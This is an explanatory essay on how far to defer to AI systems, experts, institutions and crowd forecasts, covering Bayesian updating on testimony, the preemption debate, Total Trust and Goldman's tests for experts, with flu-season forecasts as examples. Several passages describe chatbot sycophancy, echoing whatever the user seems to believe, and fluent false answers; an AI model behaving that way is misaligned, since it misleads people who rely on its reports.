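# How much to trust AI systems, experts, institutions and the crowd

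## What deference is and how a report should change a belief

Deference means letting a source's opinion settle or shift one's own because it is that source's opinion. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without following the pathology defers to the doctor. Most of people's beliefs about medicine, history and distant places also rest on deference, because nobody can check more than a small fraction of them firsthand. Philosophers discuss the practice under the name of testimony. Psychologists and statisticians, who tend to speak of advice or source reliability, have added experiments and formulas. All of them face the question of how much weight a source deserves, especially when sources disagree.

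### One question, four answers

In early January 2026, someone in the United States planning to visit a frail grandparent might have wanted to know whether the flu season would be severe. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had forecast a moderate season the previous August. The season before had been high-severity, and according to the trade-press report *CDC Predicts Possibility of Higher COVID-19 Hospitalizations for 2025-26 Season*, CDC had never recorded two high-severity seasons in a row since it began grading them in 2003–04. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, were less sure. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update January 2026* (2026) gave a 44% chance of high or very high severity, up from about 28% in mid-December.

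At the same time, Mahatole quoted two physicians in *CDC says 2025-26 flu season 'moderately severe' as cases hit 11 million*. Eric Ascher, a family doctor at a New York hospital, thought the peak was still at least a week or two away, and blamed the surge on low vaccination and a vaccine that only partly matched the virus. Aaron Milstone, a professor of paediatrics at Johns Hopkins, thought it was too early to draw that conclusion. Neither gave odds on the season as a whole, though Ascher's comments would have led a reader to expect worse. The chatbot's answer has to be invented, so suppose it said that the season would be severe.

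The season turned out to be moderate. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* also dates the peak of flu hospitalisations to the week ending December 27, so if Ascher had hospital admissions in mind, the peak had already passed. This is not enough to show that the agency is the better forecaster. One case can't show that a forecaster was wrong to give 44% to something that didn't happen, and scoring rules such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes) need many cases.

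### How each kind of source can fail

The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Many chatbots can also search the web before replying. The first stage rewards likely wording, whether or not it is true, so a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. The later training can cause another fault, sycophancy, a tendency to drift towards whatever the user seems to believe. A worried grandchild who asks "it's going to be a terrible flu year, isn't it?" may get a different answer from one who asks neutrally.

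In *Experts*, a much-discussed philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) says an expert must hold a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain and have the skill to apply them to new questions there. He separates this from reputational expertise, which is being widely believed to have it. Interests can also bend a real expert's conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing more promising drugs to study, so it is at best an upper bound on the bias. Expertise may also not carry over to a related task, so a doctor who is excellent at treating flu may have no special skill at forecasting epidemics.

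A public agency has data and staff that no individual can match, but it can keep its name after losing the people and procedures that earned its reputation. KSL's *Respiratory virus season has arrived. Flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines are available* describes autumn 2026, after sweeping changes to CDC's vaccine advisory committee. CDC posted guidance to follow the previous year's flu and COVID-19 recommendations, while medical organisations reviewed the evidence themselves and several issued their own advice. Someone who learned to trust the agency a decade ago needs to check whether the same process still produces its recommendations.

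A crowd forecast combines many people's estimates in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. This fails if the people share the same mistake or if there are very few of them. A November 2025 copy of Metaculus' question page *What will be the CDC's In-Season Flu Severity Assessment for 2025-2026?* (2025) shows two forecasters. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update March 2026* (2026) reports that the site's staff had set aside the general community's numbers for COVID-19 and measles as erroneous and used only those of its professional forecasters.

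### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and deference

People use the word "trust" for several different ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the one trusted, so either can exist without the other. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier argues that a person who trusted can feel betrayed when let down, while a person who merely relied can only feel disappointed, as when an alarm clock fails to ring. She thinks the difference is that trust counts on the other's goodwill. Other philosophers hold that people trust whenever they see little risk in relying, which critics reject because it erases the difference between trust and reliance. This dispute matters less for judging what is true than for friendship, because a source such as a crowd's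 median has no goodwill, and the person using it needs it to be accurate.

Reliance is acting on a source's advice, regardless of one's attitude toward the source. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who respected their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the accuracy of AI systems but used them heavily because the systems were private and available at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this pattern is, but they show that how much people rely on a source can differ from how much they trust its knowledge.

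Deference concerns belief, whereas reliance concerns action. A walker who doubts a forecast of rain but packs an umbrella anyway, because it weighs little, relies on the forecast without deferring to it. A smoker who fully believes the doctor's warning but lights up anyway defers without relying. Persuasion differs from both because it rests on the evidence itself. If Milstone laid out the hospital data and a reader followed the reasoning, the reader would believe the conclusion because of the data. Goldman argues that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons and can at most have reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

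Over-deference is giving a source more weight than its accuracy on the question warrants, and under-deference is giving it less. A person who ignores an accurate warning is as far from the right belief as one who believes an equally misleading warning, even if the first person looks more independent-minded. Measuring either mistake requires a standard for how much weight a report warrants.

### Bayes' rule for a report

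The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. As *BASIL* (2025), a work on sycophancy in chatbots, sets out, it needs a prior (the probability before the evidence), the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Goldman applies the rule to testimony by treating the expert's opinion itself as the evidence. With H for the claim and "yes" for the source's report that H is true:

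P(H given yes) = P(H) × P(yes if H) ÷ ( P(H) × P(yes if H) + P(not H) × P(yes if not H) )

Suppose the grandchild starts at 30% for a severe season, close to the mid-December Metaculus figure, and the source predicts a severe season before 80% of severe seasons and 20% of the others. Out of 100 seasons like this one, 30 would be severe, and the source would correctly predict 24 of them. It would also wrongly predict a severe season in 14 of the other 70. Since 24 of its 38 predictions of a severe season would be right, such a prediction should raise the grandchild's belief from 30% to 63%.

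Suppose a more alarmist source also says yes before 80% of severe seasons, but says yes before 60% of the others too. It would give 24 true yeses and 42 false ones, so a yes would raise the belief only to 36%. Someone who checked only how often each source spots a severe season would rate the two sources equal.

The rule is easier to remember in terms of odds. The new odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of yeses in true cases divided by the rate in false ones. If the prior odds are 3 to 7 (30%), a yes from the first source, with a ratio of 4, raises them to 12 to 7, and a yes from the second, with a ratio of 1.33, raises them to 4 to 7. All the rows below start from 30%.

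| Says yes when true | Says yes when false | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 8% | 2% | 63% | 29% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 63% |

An alarm from a source that almost never raises one (8% and 2%) should change a belief as much as an alarm from the 80% and 20% source, but silence from the first source is almost no evidence. A source with equal rates provides no evidence, however often it is right. Sycophancy does so much damage because a chatbot that echoes the asker's fear says yes whether or not the fear is sound. The source in the last row is wrong so reliably that a listener who knew its rates could learn from it by believing the opposite of what it says.

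A very wide forecast should also change a reader's belief less. In November 2026, CDC's forecasters expected between 8,300 and 34,400 flu admissions in the week ending November 28, according to dpa-AFX's *CDC Warns Of Rising Flu Activity Across US As Hospitalizations Increase* (2026). That range may accurately reflect what anyone could know, but it gives a reader little reason to expect a mild flu season rather than a severe one.

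The prior matters as much as the source. Suppose a source says yes 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Someone who began at 5% should rise to only 17% after hearing a yes, so two people with different priors can weigh the same report correctly and still disagree. The same rule applies to a source that gives probabilities. The listener asks how much more likely the source is to announce "44%" before a severe season than before a mild one.

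Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, used a program that guesses from a photograph whether a person is over 21. It answered "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. Half the people photographed were over 21, so the right belief before seeing the program's guess was 50%. An "over" should raise that to about 73%, and an "under" should lower it to about 20%. An "under" therefore deserves more weight than an "over", which the program's overall accuracy of 76% doesn't show.

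### A source on a kind of question

The two rates apply to a source only on a particular kind of question, which can be as narrow as when a disease will peak. When CDC checked its August 2025 outlook against what happened, its forecast of a moderate flu season had held. It had also expected a COVID-19 peak similar to the previous winter's or higher, but the actual peak was less than half as high, at 2.0 weekly hospitalisations per 100,000 people compared with 4.2 the winter before. Yet the agency's modelling had predicted the timing of that peak to within about a week.

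CDC had forecast that the peak for RSV, a respiratory virus most dangerous to infants and the old, would be within 20% of the previous one, and it judged the result consistent with that forecast. The published peak rate fell from 3.9 to 3.0, a drop of 23%. The miss is small, but an institution that grades its own forecasts can round in its own favour, so a reader who counts the successes it reports may overestimate its accuracy.

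The rates also change with circumstances. CDC publishes a combined forecast of flu admissions, which drew on 31 modelling groups in the first week of January 2026. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026), CDC warned that the forecasts had been performing worse while admissions were climbing. An average taken over quiet weeks would have overstated the forecast's accuracy for the period when people most want one.

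### Why the rates are usually unknown

Narrower kinds of question fit the case at hand better, but they leave fewer past cases to learn from. For example, only two of the eight flu seasons from 2017–18 to 2024–25 were classified as high severity across all ages. Even if a source had predicted every autumn whether the coming season would be severe, we would have only two of its predictions from before severe seasons. That is too few to tell whether it correctly predicts 80% of severe seasons or 40%. Most sources have not made a prediction every autumn, or nobody recorded their predictions. Sources also change, as when a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, so their past records may no longer apply.

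Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, contrast two ways of estimating the missing rates, one of which uses outcomes. For example, people eventually learn for certain who was pregnant, so manufacturers can test a pregnancy test extensively before selling it, and buyers don't have to work out its reliability themselves. A listener who learns the outcomes can count how often a source was right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of people using one AI system with different accuracy on different tasks, describes the standard method, which treats the listener's first impression as a number of imagined past successes and failures. A person who starts with 8 imagined successes and 2 failures, then sees the source get 5 of 10 real answers right, should move from 80% to 65%. One who starts with 80 and 20 should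 move only to 77%. The listener has to keep a separate count for each kind of question, and a count of right answers alone still does not give the two rates needed for Bayes' rule.

The other way to judge a source is by how well its claims fit what the listener already believes, and people fall back on this when outcomes are missing. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people did something like this in simple scenarios, where an unexpected claim changed their view of the person who made it. In one of the models that Merdes and colleagues examine, from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss, and the listener is unsure which. Suppose the listener thinks each possibility is 50% likely and the claim is 30% likely to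 be true. If the source then says the claim is true, the listener's probability for the claim rises to 56%, while the probability that the source is reliable falls to 38%. If the listener had already been 90% sure of the claim, the same answer would have raised the probability that the source is reliable to 64%.

This is partly reasonable, since a stranger who reports that the moon landings were faked has given evidence that they are unreliable. But the method favors sources that agree with the listener, so a listener who starts out wrong will lose trust in the sources that could have helped. Merdes and colleagues add that when people revise both beliefs one report at a time, the order of the reports can change their conclusions, which is hard to defend as rational. They conclude that neither of the two leading models they test can bring a listener to justified trust in unknown sources without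 outside help. That help has to be evidence about the source that does not depend on the listener's own opinion of the disputed claim.

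## Whether to replace your own judgement or add to it

Bayes' rule keeps the listener's own reasons in the calculation, as the prior. In *Epistemic Authority*, however, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that a real authority's opinion should replace a person's other reasons on a question. If a cardiologist tells a patient that a chest pain is harmless, the patient should believe it because the cardiologist does. He need not forget what he has read online, but he should no longer base his belief on it, even if it agrees with the cardiologist. Under the rival total evidence view, the cardiologist's opinion is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, for the patient to weigh with the rest.

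### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument goes back to Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. As Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022) explains it, someone who always adopts the opinion of a more reliable source will be wrong only as often as the source is, and will do worse if they let their own reasons interfere.

Suppose the cardiologist answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the patient 70%, their mistakes are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, and the cardiologist will be right on 27 of those. A patient who always follows the cardiologist gets 90 answers right, while one who keeps his own answer in half of the disagreements gets 80.

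So the argument is right about which answer this patient should accept, but he can still use his own opinion to judge how likely that answer is to be right. The cardiologist is right 95% of the time when the two agree (63 times out of 66), but only 79% of the time when they disagree. If the patient discards his own opinion, he will be 90% sure in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they don't. Taking his opinion into account would improve his Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084. That is a small gain compared with the ten answers he would lose by trusting himself too often, so preemption may still be the safer habit for people who overrate their own judgement. Jennifer Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that neither always adding one's reasons to an authority's nor always replacing them works as a general policy.

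### Objections to preemption

Authorities can lack information that a layperson has. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may never have considered what led his student to the higher altitude.

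Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, allow the layperson to weigh evidence this good, because a question that anyone can settle by looking no longer falls within the astronomer's expertise. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose her authority when the layperson does see the comet, which is odd. Both sides agree that the layperson should believe their own eyes, so they disagree here mostly about what to call an authority.

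Preemptionists also worry that people who keep their own reasons will count them twice. If the cardiologist knows that the patient's father had heart disease, the cardiologist has already taken it into account, and a patient who adds it again gives it double weight. Critics such as Katherine Dormandy answer that a reason and an expert's opinion are different facts, and that together they can support a belief better than the opinion alone. This answer helps a patient who doesn't know whether the cardiologist knew about the father. If the cardiologist clearly did know and weighed it properly, the patient should add little or nothing.

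The most serious objection concerns people who have chosen the wrong authority. Lackey imagines someone raised among white supremacists or terrorists who sincerely judges that the group's leaders are more likely than themselves to be right. If this person sets aside all their own reasons, they lose what might have shown them the mistake. Grundmann replies that laypeople can still check an authority without expertise in the subject. They can notice that it contradicts itself, that other authorities disagree, or that its claims conflict with what is known in another field. Zagzebski herself discusses a trusted doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority.

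Jäger thinks such checks will sometimes fail, since a closed community may have no dissenting authorities and its doctrine may be consistent. He prefers to say that only someone who really is much better placed counts as an authority, so the extremist leader was never one. This preserves the definition but, as he admits, doesn't help people who pick the wrong authorities.

Preemption may also hinder understanding. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger contrasts Zagzebski's "Hobbesian" approach with a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see which of their reasons are good and how they fit together. For example, a maths teacher wants a pupil to find the faulty step in an attempt, which the pupil can't do after discarding all of it. Zagzebski can answer that replacing reasons does not mean ignoring them, so the pupil could accept the teacher's answer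 and still study the attempt. Some critics doubt that people can think a reason is good without letting it affect what they believe.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

Zagzebski's definition lets an object or even a strategy count as an authority, so it does not exclude machines. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls AI systems "artificial epistemic authorities" if they are reliably and substantially better than their users in some domain and can help them reach the truth there. The case for preemption looks stronger for such a system than for a human expert. A program that reads scans, for example, doesn't get tired and may be more accurate than any available doctor.

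Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI because he thinks AI makes the standard problems with preemption worse. Users who know that a system has an excellent record may assume it has already considered their reasons, even when it had no access to them. Systems that choose what people read can also shape the evidence people would use to check them. A doctor who replaces her own reading of a scan with an unexplained verdict loses her reasons without being given new ones. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their knowledge, but Lange says that AI systems show no such signs.

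He offers these as arguments and doesn't measure any of the effects. The complaint about missing reasons and hesitation fits a classifier that returns a single word better than it fits a chatbot. Chatbots hedge and explain their answers at length, but it is hard to know whether the hedges and explanations are reliable.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view with four conditions under which a user should withhold or reconsider deference. Suppose a dermatologist's software labels a mole harmless. She should not simply defer if the software hasn't been validated for the case, such as a child's skin when all the tests were on adults. The same applies if there is evidence that the software is biased or makes recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if she has a reason of her own that the software plausibly did not consider, such as the mole having started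 to bleed last week. If none of these conditions applies, she defers.

This is closer to preemption than the name suggests. Lange describes the system's output as a contribution to the user's reasons, but under his rule the user defers in all but four exceptions. Under Bayes' rule, the dermatologist would count even a slight suspicion, though it would rarely change her decision. The condition about unconsidered reasons is also hard to apply, because users seldom know what a system took into account. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing fact and asking again, but that would be a poor test with a sycophantic chatbot.

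Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify as authorities and that narrow medical imaging tools come closest. He requires sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when something is wrong. A more capable model doesn't automatically meet the last two requirements.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts at all, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which accurate prediction does not supply. On this account, a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Questions about trust and any duty to defer should then be about the hybrid.

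When someone is deciding how much to trust a source, the source's understanding matters mainly because it helps predict accuracy on unfamiliar cases. A program that has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner may fail at the next hospital, while a radiologist who understands the disease probably won't. But if the program has also been accurate at many other hospitals, its lack of understanding is little reason to discount its answer at one more.

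Rico Hauswald would redefine authority to include AI systems, partly because people already defer to things that have no beliefs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help anyone decide when to rely on a machine. Bell would treat an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, and apply what philosophers have worked out about human sources wherever the system is like them in the relevant way. This avoids the question of whether the system has beliefs or intentions.

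### Reflection and modest experts

The debate over preemption leaves open what it means to defer to someone's probabilities. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues give a mathematical answer in *Deference Done Better* (2021). They use "expert" for anything people should defer to, which can include a well-informed person, the objective chances or one's own evidence.

The best-known principle is Reflection. If a listener learns that the expert's probability for a claim is t, the listener's own probability should become t:

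P(H given that the expert's probability for H is t) = t

Reflection, the rule that a listener who learns the expert's probability should adopt it, fails for modest experts, who are unsure whether their own opinions deserve deference. Suppose "the expert" is whichever of two epidemiologists, Ito and Marsh, has the better judgement. Ito is 70% confident that she is the better judge, and Marsh is only 40% confident that Ito is. A listener who knows this learns that the expert's probability for "Ito is the better judge" is 70%. Only Ito holds that opinion, so she must be the expert, and the listener should be 100% sure of it. But Reflection requires the listener to be only 70% sure. No consistent set of probabilities allows both, so under Reflection nobody could defer to an expert who might be modest.

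People rarely make claims about who is the better judge, but self-doubt affects ordinary forecasts too. Suppose Ito thinks there is a 70% chance that her judgement is better than Marsh's. She thinks a severe flu season is 80% likely if her judgement is the better one and 50% likely if Marsh's is. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%. A listener who has learned that Ito is the better judge should use 80%, because the 9-point difference comes from a doubt that the listener no longer has.

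New Reflection makes this correction by having the listener adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. This allows for modesty, but it is too weak. Suppose instead that Ito and Marsh each give only 20% to being the better judge, and the listener is at 50%. Whichever of them is the expert then puts 80% on the wrong name. The listener still satisfies New Reflection, because Ito would become certain that she was the better judge if she were told so, and the listener would agree. Yet if the listener let the expert bet at even odds on who was the better judge, the expert would lose every time, while picking either name without help would break even on average. Dorst and colleagues call such a source an anti-expert, and conclude that satisfying New Reflection can't be enough for deference.

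### Total Trust

Their own principle, Total Trust, asks for less precision than Reflection but covers more than single claims. It uses expectations, which are averages weighted by probability. For any quantity X and any number t:

Expectation of X (given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

If a listener learns that the expert expects at least 20,000 flu admissions next week, the listener should also expect at least 20,000. The principle also covers claims, because a claim can be treated as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false.

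Total Trust gives the right result in both cases above. When Ito gives herself 70% and Marsh gives her 40%, learning that the expert gives Ito at least 70% raises the listener's probability for her to 100%, which the principle allows. In the anti-expert case, learning that the expert gives Ito at least 80% shows that the expert is Marsh, so the listener's probability for Ito falls to 0%, which violates the principle.

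Dorst and colleagues prove that a listener has Total Trust in an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, the listener would prefer to let the expert choose for them, using the expert's probabilities and the listener's goals. Suppose the expert will announce either a 70% or a 30% chance of a severe flu season, and the listener lacks Total Trust because they would be only 60% confident after hearing 70%. Someone offers the listener either $65 in cash or a ticket that pays $100 if the season is severe. An expert at 70% would take the ticket, which the listener would then value at only $60. An expert at 30% would take the cash. The listener therefore does better by refusing to delegate and taking the $65 in either case.

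Trusting the expert about each claim separately is not enough. In one example, a bet pays 29 in one possible situation, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in a third. The listener trusts the expert on every claim, and on every claim conditional on another. The expert would accept the bet under any of the three opinions the expert might hold, yet the listener expects to lose 0.26 on it. Total Trust rules this out because it applies to the bet's payoff as well as to the claims.

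Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, unless the two are certain to match. This must hold under every scoring rule that gives people no incentive to misreport what they think. Expecting the expert to have a better Brier score is not enough. Dorst and colleagues construct a listener who expects this on every claim and still fails Total Trust. A source with the better Brier score could therefore be the wrong one to put in charge of some decisions.

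The principle also requires the listener's opinion to be a weighted average of the opinions the expert might hold. If Ito gives herself 70% and Marsh gives her 40%, a listener who stays at 90% isn't deferring, because the listener already knows that the expert's number is lower, whichever of them is the expert.

### Trust on one subject

Everything so far concerns deferring to an expert on all questions, which hardly anyone should do with another person. People trust the weather service about rain tomorrow but have no reason to ask it whether to throw out old bananas. The local version of Total Trust applies only to quantities settled by the answer to a particular question, such as tomorrow's rainfall. It also has to hold in the other direction, so that when listeners learn that the expert's estimate is at most t, their own estimate is also at most t.

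Suppose the weather service only ever gives rain a 100%, 60% or 0% chance. A listener thinks four outcomes are equally likely:

| Forecast | What happens |
|---|---|
| 100% | Rain |
| 60% | Rain |
| 60% | No rain |
| 0% | No rain |

When the service forecasts a 60% chance of rain, this listener should put the chance at 50%, which violates Reflection even if the service has no doubts about itself. Total Trust still holds for rain. It rains in two cases out of three when the forecast is at least 60%, and in one out of three when the forecast is at most 60%.

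Without a forecast, the listener would put the chance of rain at 50% every day, and would rather let the weather service decide when to carry an umbrella. But the listener can do even better by hearing the forecast and treating "60%" as 50%. So a person can think a source is more accurate than they are on a question and still have something to add, which is hard to reconcile with preemption as a general rule. Dorst and colleagues prove that, for any single quantity, local trust is equivalent to expecting the source's estimate to be more accurate than your own. They have proved only one direction of the corresponding claim about decisions, and conjecture the other.

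### Epistemic modesty

These principles assume that the listener knows which source to treat as the expert. On most public questions, the listener is one of many people of differing ability who have opinions. Gregory Lewis, in the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person.

Lewis starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's arguments about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either, and should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too, because being Adam is not evidence that Adam is right. Adam also can't add his arguments about the leaves to that estimate, since his 80% already includes them.

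Averaging two people's estimates can fail when they have seen different evidence, as Lewis notes with an example from Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed and both land heads, but each person sees only one coin, and not the same one. Each gives a 50% chance that both are heads, so averaging would leave them at 50%. Once they hear each other's estimate, both should be certain, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said 0%.

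Lewis thinks people should move almost all the way to the view of those who know much more than they do. He compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the atomic clock learns nothing new from the sundial. In practice, this means finding the relevant experts, believing what they agree on, and staying unsure where they are divided. For example, in a poll that Lewis cites, 38 prominent US economists were fairly evenly split on whether the minimum wage would reduce low-skilled employment. All of them know the simple argument that may convince a student in an introductory economics class that the policy is wrong. If the student has a new argument, Lewis advises predicting how far economists would shift on hearing it, and then showing it to some of them to find out.

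He offers little evidence that this works better than a milder modesty. He says the contrarians people most admire seem to be right more often than chance but less than half the time, and he doesn't give a count.

The main difficulty is choosing the experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that vastly more powerful bombs were coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have predicted them. On whether God exists, most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to enter that field. Lewis suggests checking whether one group persuaded the other, or what a third party with access to both decided, as when the American and German governments acted as though the physicists might be right. Lewis concedes that these checks require judgement about the subject itself, which modesty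 was supposed to make unnecessary. Goldman's signs of expertise, such as credentials and past record, narrow the choice but still leave a need for judgement.

Strong modesty also seems to undermine itself. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept it, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis has no full answer and exempts the principle from its own advice, pointing out that other theories have similar problems when applied to themselves.

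A different worry is that if everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. To avoid this, Lewis suggests keeping two probabilities, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". A researcher can argue publicly for the first and bet on the second. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who defends his own theories in debate but thinks he should carry out the consensus policy if he were made dictator.

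Reporting only the probability you reached after listening to others can mislead people. Suppose Adam says 80%, and Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing him but announces only the 60%. Charlie, who is at 40% himself, then averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. The average of the three original opinions is 53%, and Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's view twice. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends sharing the probability you had before listening to others, and naming the people whose views you then took into account.

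Keeping two numbers does not give people a motive to do the research. Lewis accepts that few people may be able to spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong, and that people who do groundbreaking work may generally have to be overconfident.

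## Judging experts and institutions without a record of scored predictions

Someone who has decided to defer still has to choose whom to defer to, and usually nobody has scored the candidates' predictions. In the hard case, which Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem, two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which is more credible. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. A juror faces this problem when two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed. A third engineer would not, because she could compare their claims with what she already knew about bridges.

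A juror can often judge an eyewitness without having seen the crime, by learning whether the witness was there and how good his eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people whose claims rest on study. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

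### Arguments

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, whose truth a novice can't assess, and exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check. Suppose an engineer testifies that a grade of steel turns brittle at minus ten and that the temperature on the night in question was minus fifteen. Most jurors can't assess the first claim, but they may be able to check the second, and the engineer loses some credibility if it is wrong. Most of the argument will be esoteric, though. Even a juror who accepted every premise would struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, or what contrary evidence the engineer left out.

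The juror may still learn something from how the debate goes. The first engineer might offer a rebuttal whenever the second presents evidence, while the second never rebuts the first. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. The juror can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but one good explanation is that the first engineer knows more, and people who know more are more often right. The inference is weak because the juror may mistake a confident but irrelevant reply for a rebuttal.

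Goldman considers speed and smoothness much poorer signs of expertise. An expert who answers at once may have thought about the objection before, or may have had a good coach. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay for it, as they do in American courts. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

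### Agreement and credentials

A novice can often use a joint statement or a survey of the field to find out what most specialists think. American courts applied a similar test from 1923 to 1993, when the governing rule admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had "gained general acceptance" in its field. General acceptance is still among the criteria the Supreme Court later recommended to judges.

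The number of experts who agree can mislead a novice, since a guru's hundred disciples add no support to the guru's opinion if they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. The novice needs some reason to think the other experts could have caught a mistake, for example by running their own experiments or looking for objections to the first expert's reasons. Goldman thinks scientists' habit of criticising each other often justifies presuming some independence, so near-unanimity deserves weight. A 60–40 split is much less useful, because the smaller group may be more reliable or less dependent on a few leaders.

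Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too. A degree shows that established members of a field were satisfied that the holder had mastered its methods and accepted its basic claims. A layperson can check a licence in a public register and see whether it covers the question at hand. But a credential is only as reliable as the field that issues it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had many credentialed members whose expertise was doubtful. In a dispute between two qualified engineers, credentials may not help a layperson choose between them.

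### Interests and biases

It is often easier to find out who pays an expert than how good the expert is. If a novice knows only that one of two rival experts has a clear reason to distort the truth, Goldman thinks the novice should favour the other. An expert can distort the truth without lying. An engineer whom defendants regularly hire has a reputation as a defence witness to protect, and may sincerely come to see cases as defendants do.

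Checking which expert has something to gain often fails because both do. It can also miss biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate how conclusive their evidence is, especially to outsiders, so a novice who consults more of them will hear the same exaggeration. The check misses interests that experts don't disclose. Knowing about an interest doesn't show that the expert's conclusion is false, but it makes a conclusion that goes against that interest more informative.

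### Past record

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence, but using it seems to require the novice to know the right answers already. He replies that a statement only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. For example, in 2000 people who didn't know astronomy could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to check. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, the novice can conclude that the person must have some special way of knowing, even without understanding how it works.

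Repairs provide the same kind of evidence, because people who have no idea how to fix an air conditioner can still see that it works again. Luck is also a poor explanation for success when there are many possible answers. The chance of guessing ten yes-or-no questions correctly is about 1 in 1,000, while the chance of picking the right remedy from 100 equally likely ones twice in a row is 1 in 10,000.

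A few verified experts can give us reason to trust many others. Goldman thinks it plausible that the students they train and the colleagues they vouch for have similar knowledge, though some teachers pass on their skill better than others.

Patients often recover without treatment, so a healer can build an impressive record by treating colds. Goldman therefore says that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, but a single patient can't observe that difference. Other claims can't be checked in time, or at all. A juror can't wait for another bridge to collapse to test expert testimony about the first, and has no opportunity to research the witnesses' earlier cases.

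### Applying the five tests to a chatbot

Fluency is some evidence of a person's expertise because people usually have to study a subject before they can talk about it easily. A chatbot can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so its fluency should not change the user's belief. A chatbot's skill at rebutting arguments is also weak evidence, since a user can ask it to rebut either of two engineers who disagree. It is more useful to ask for something the user can check, such as a calculation to repeat or a document to open.

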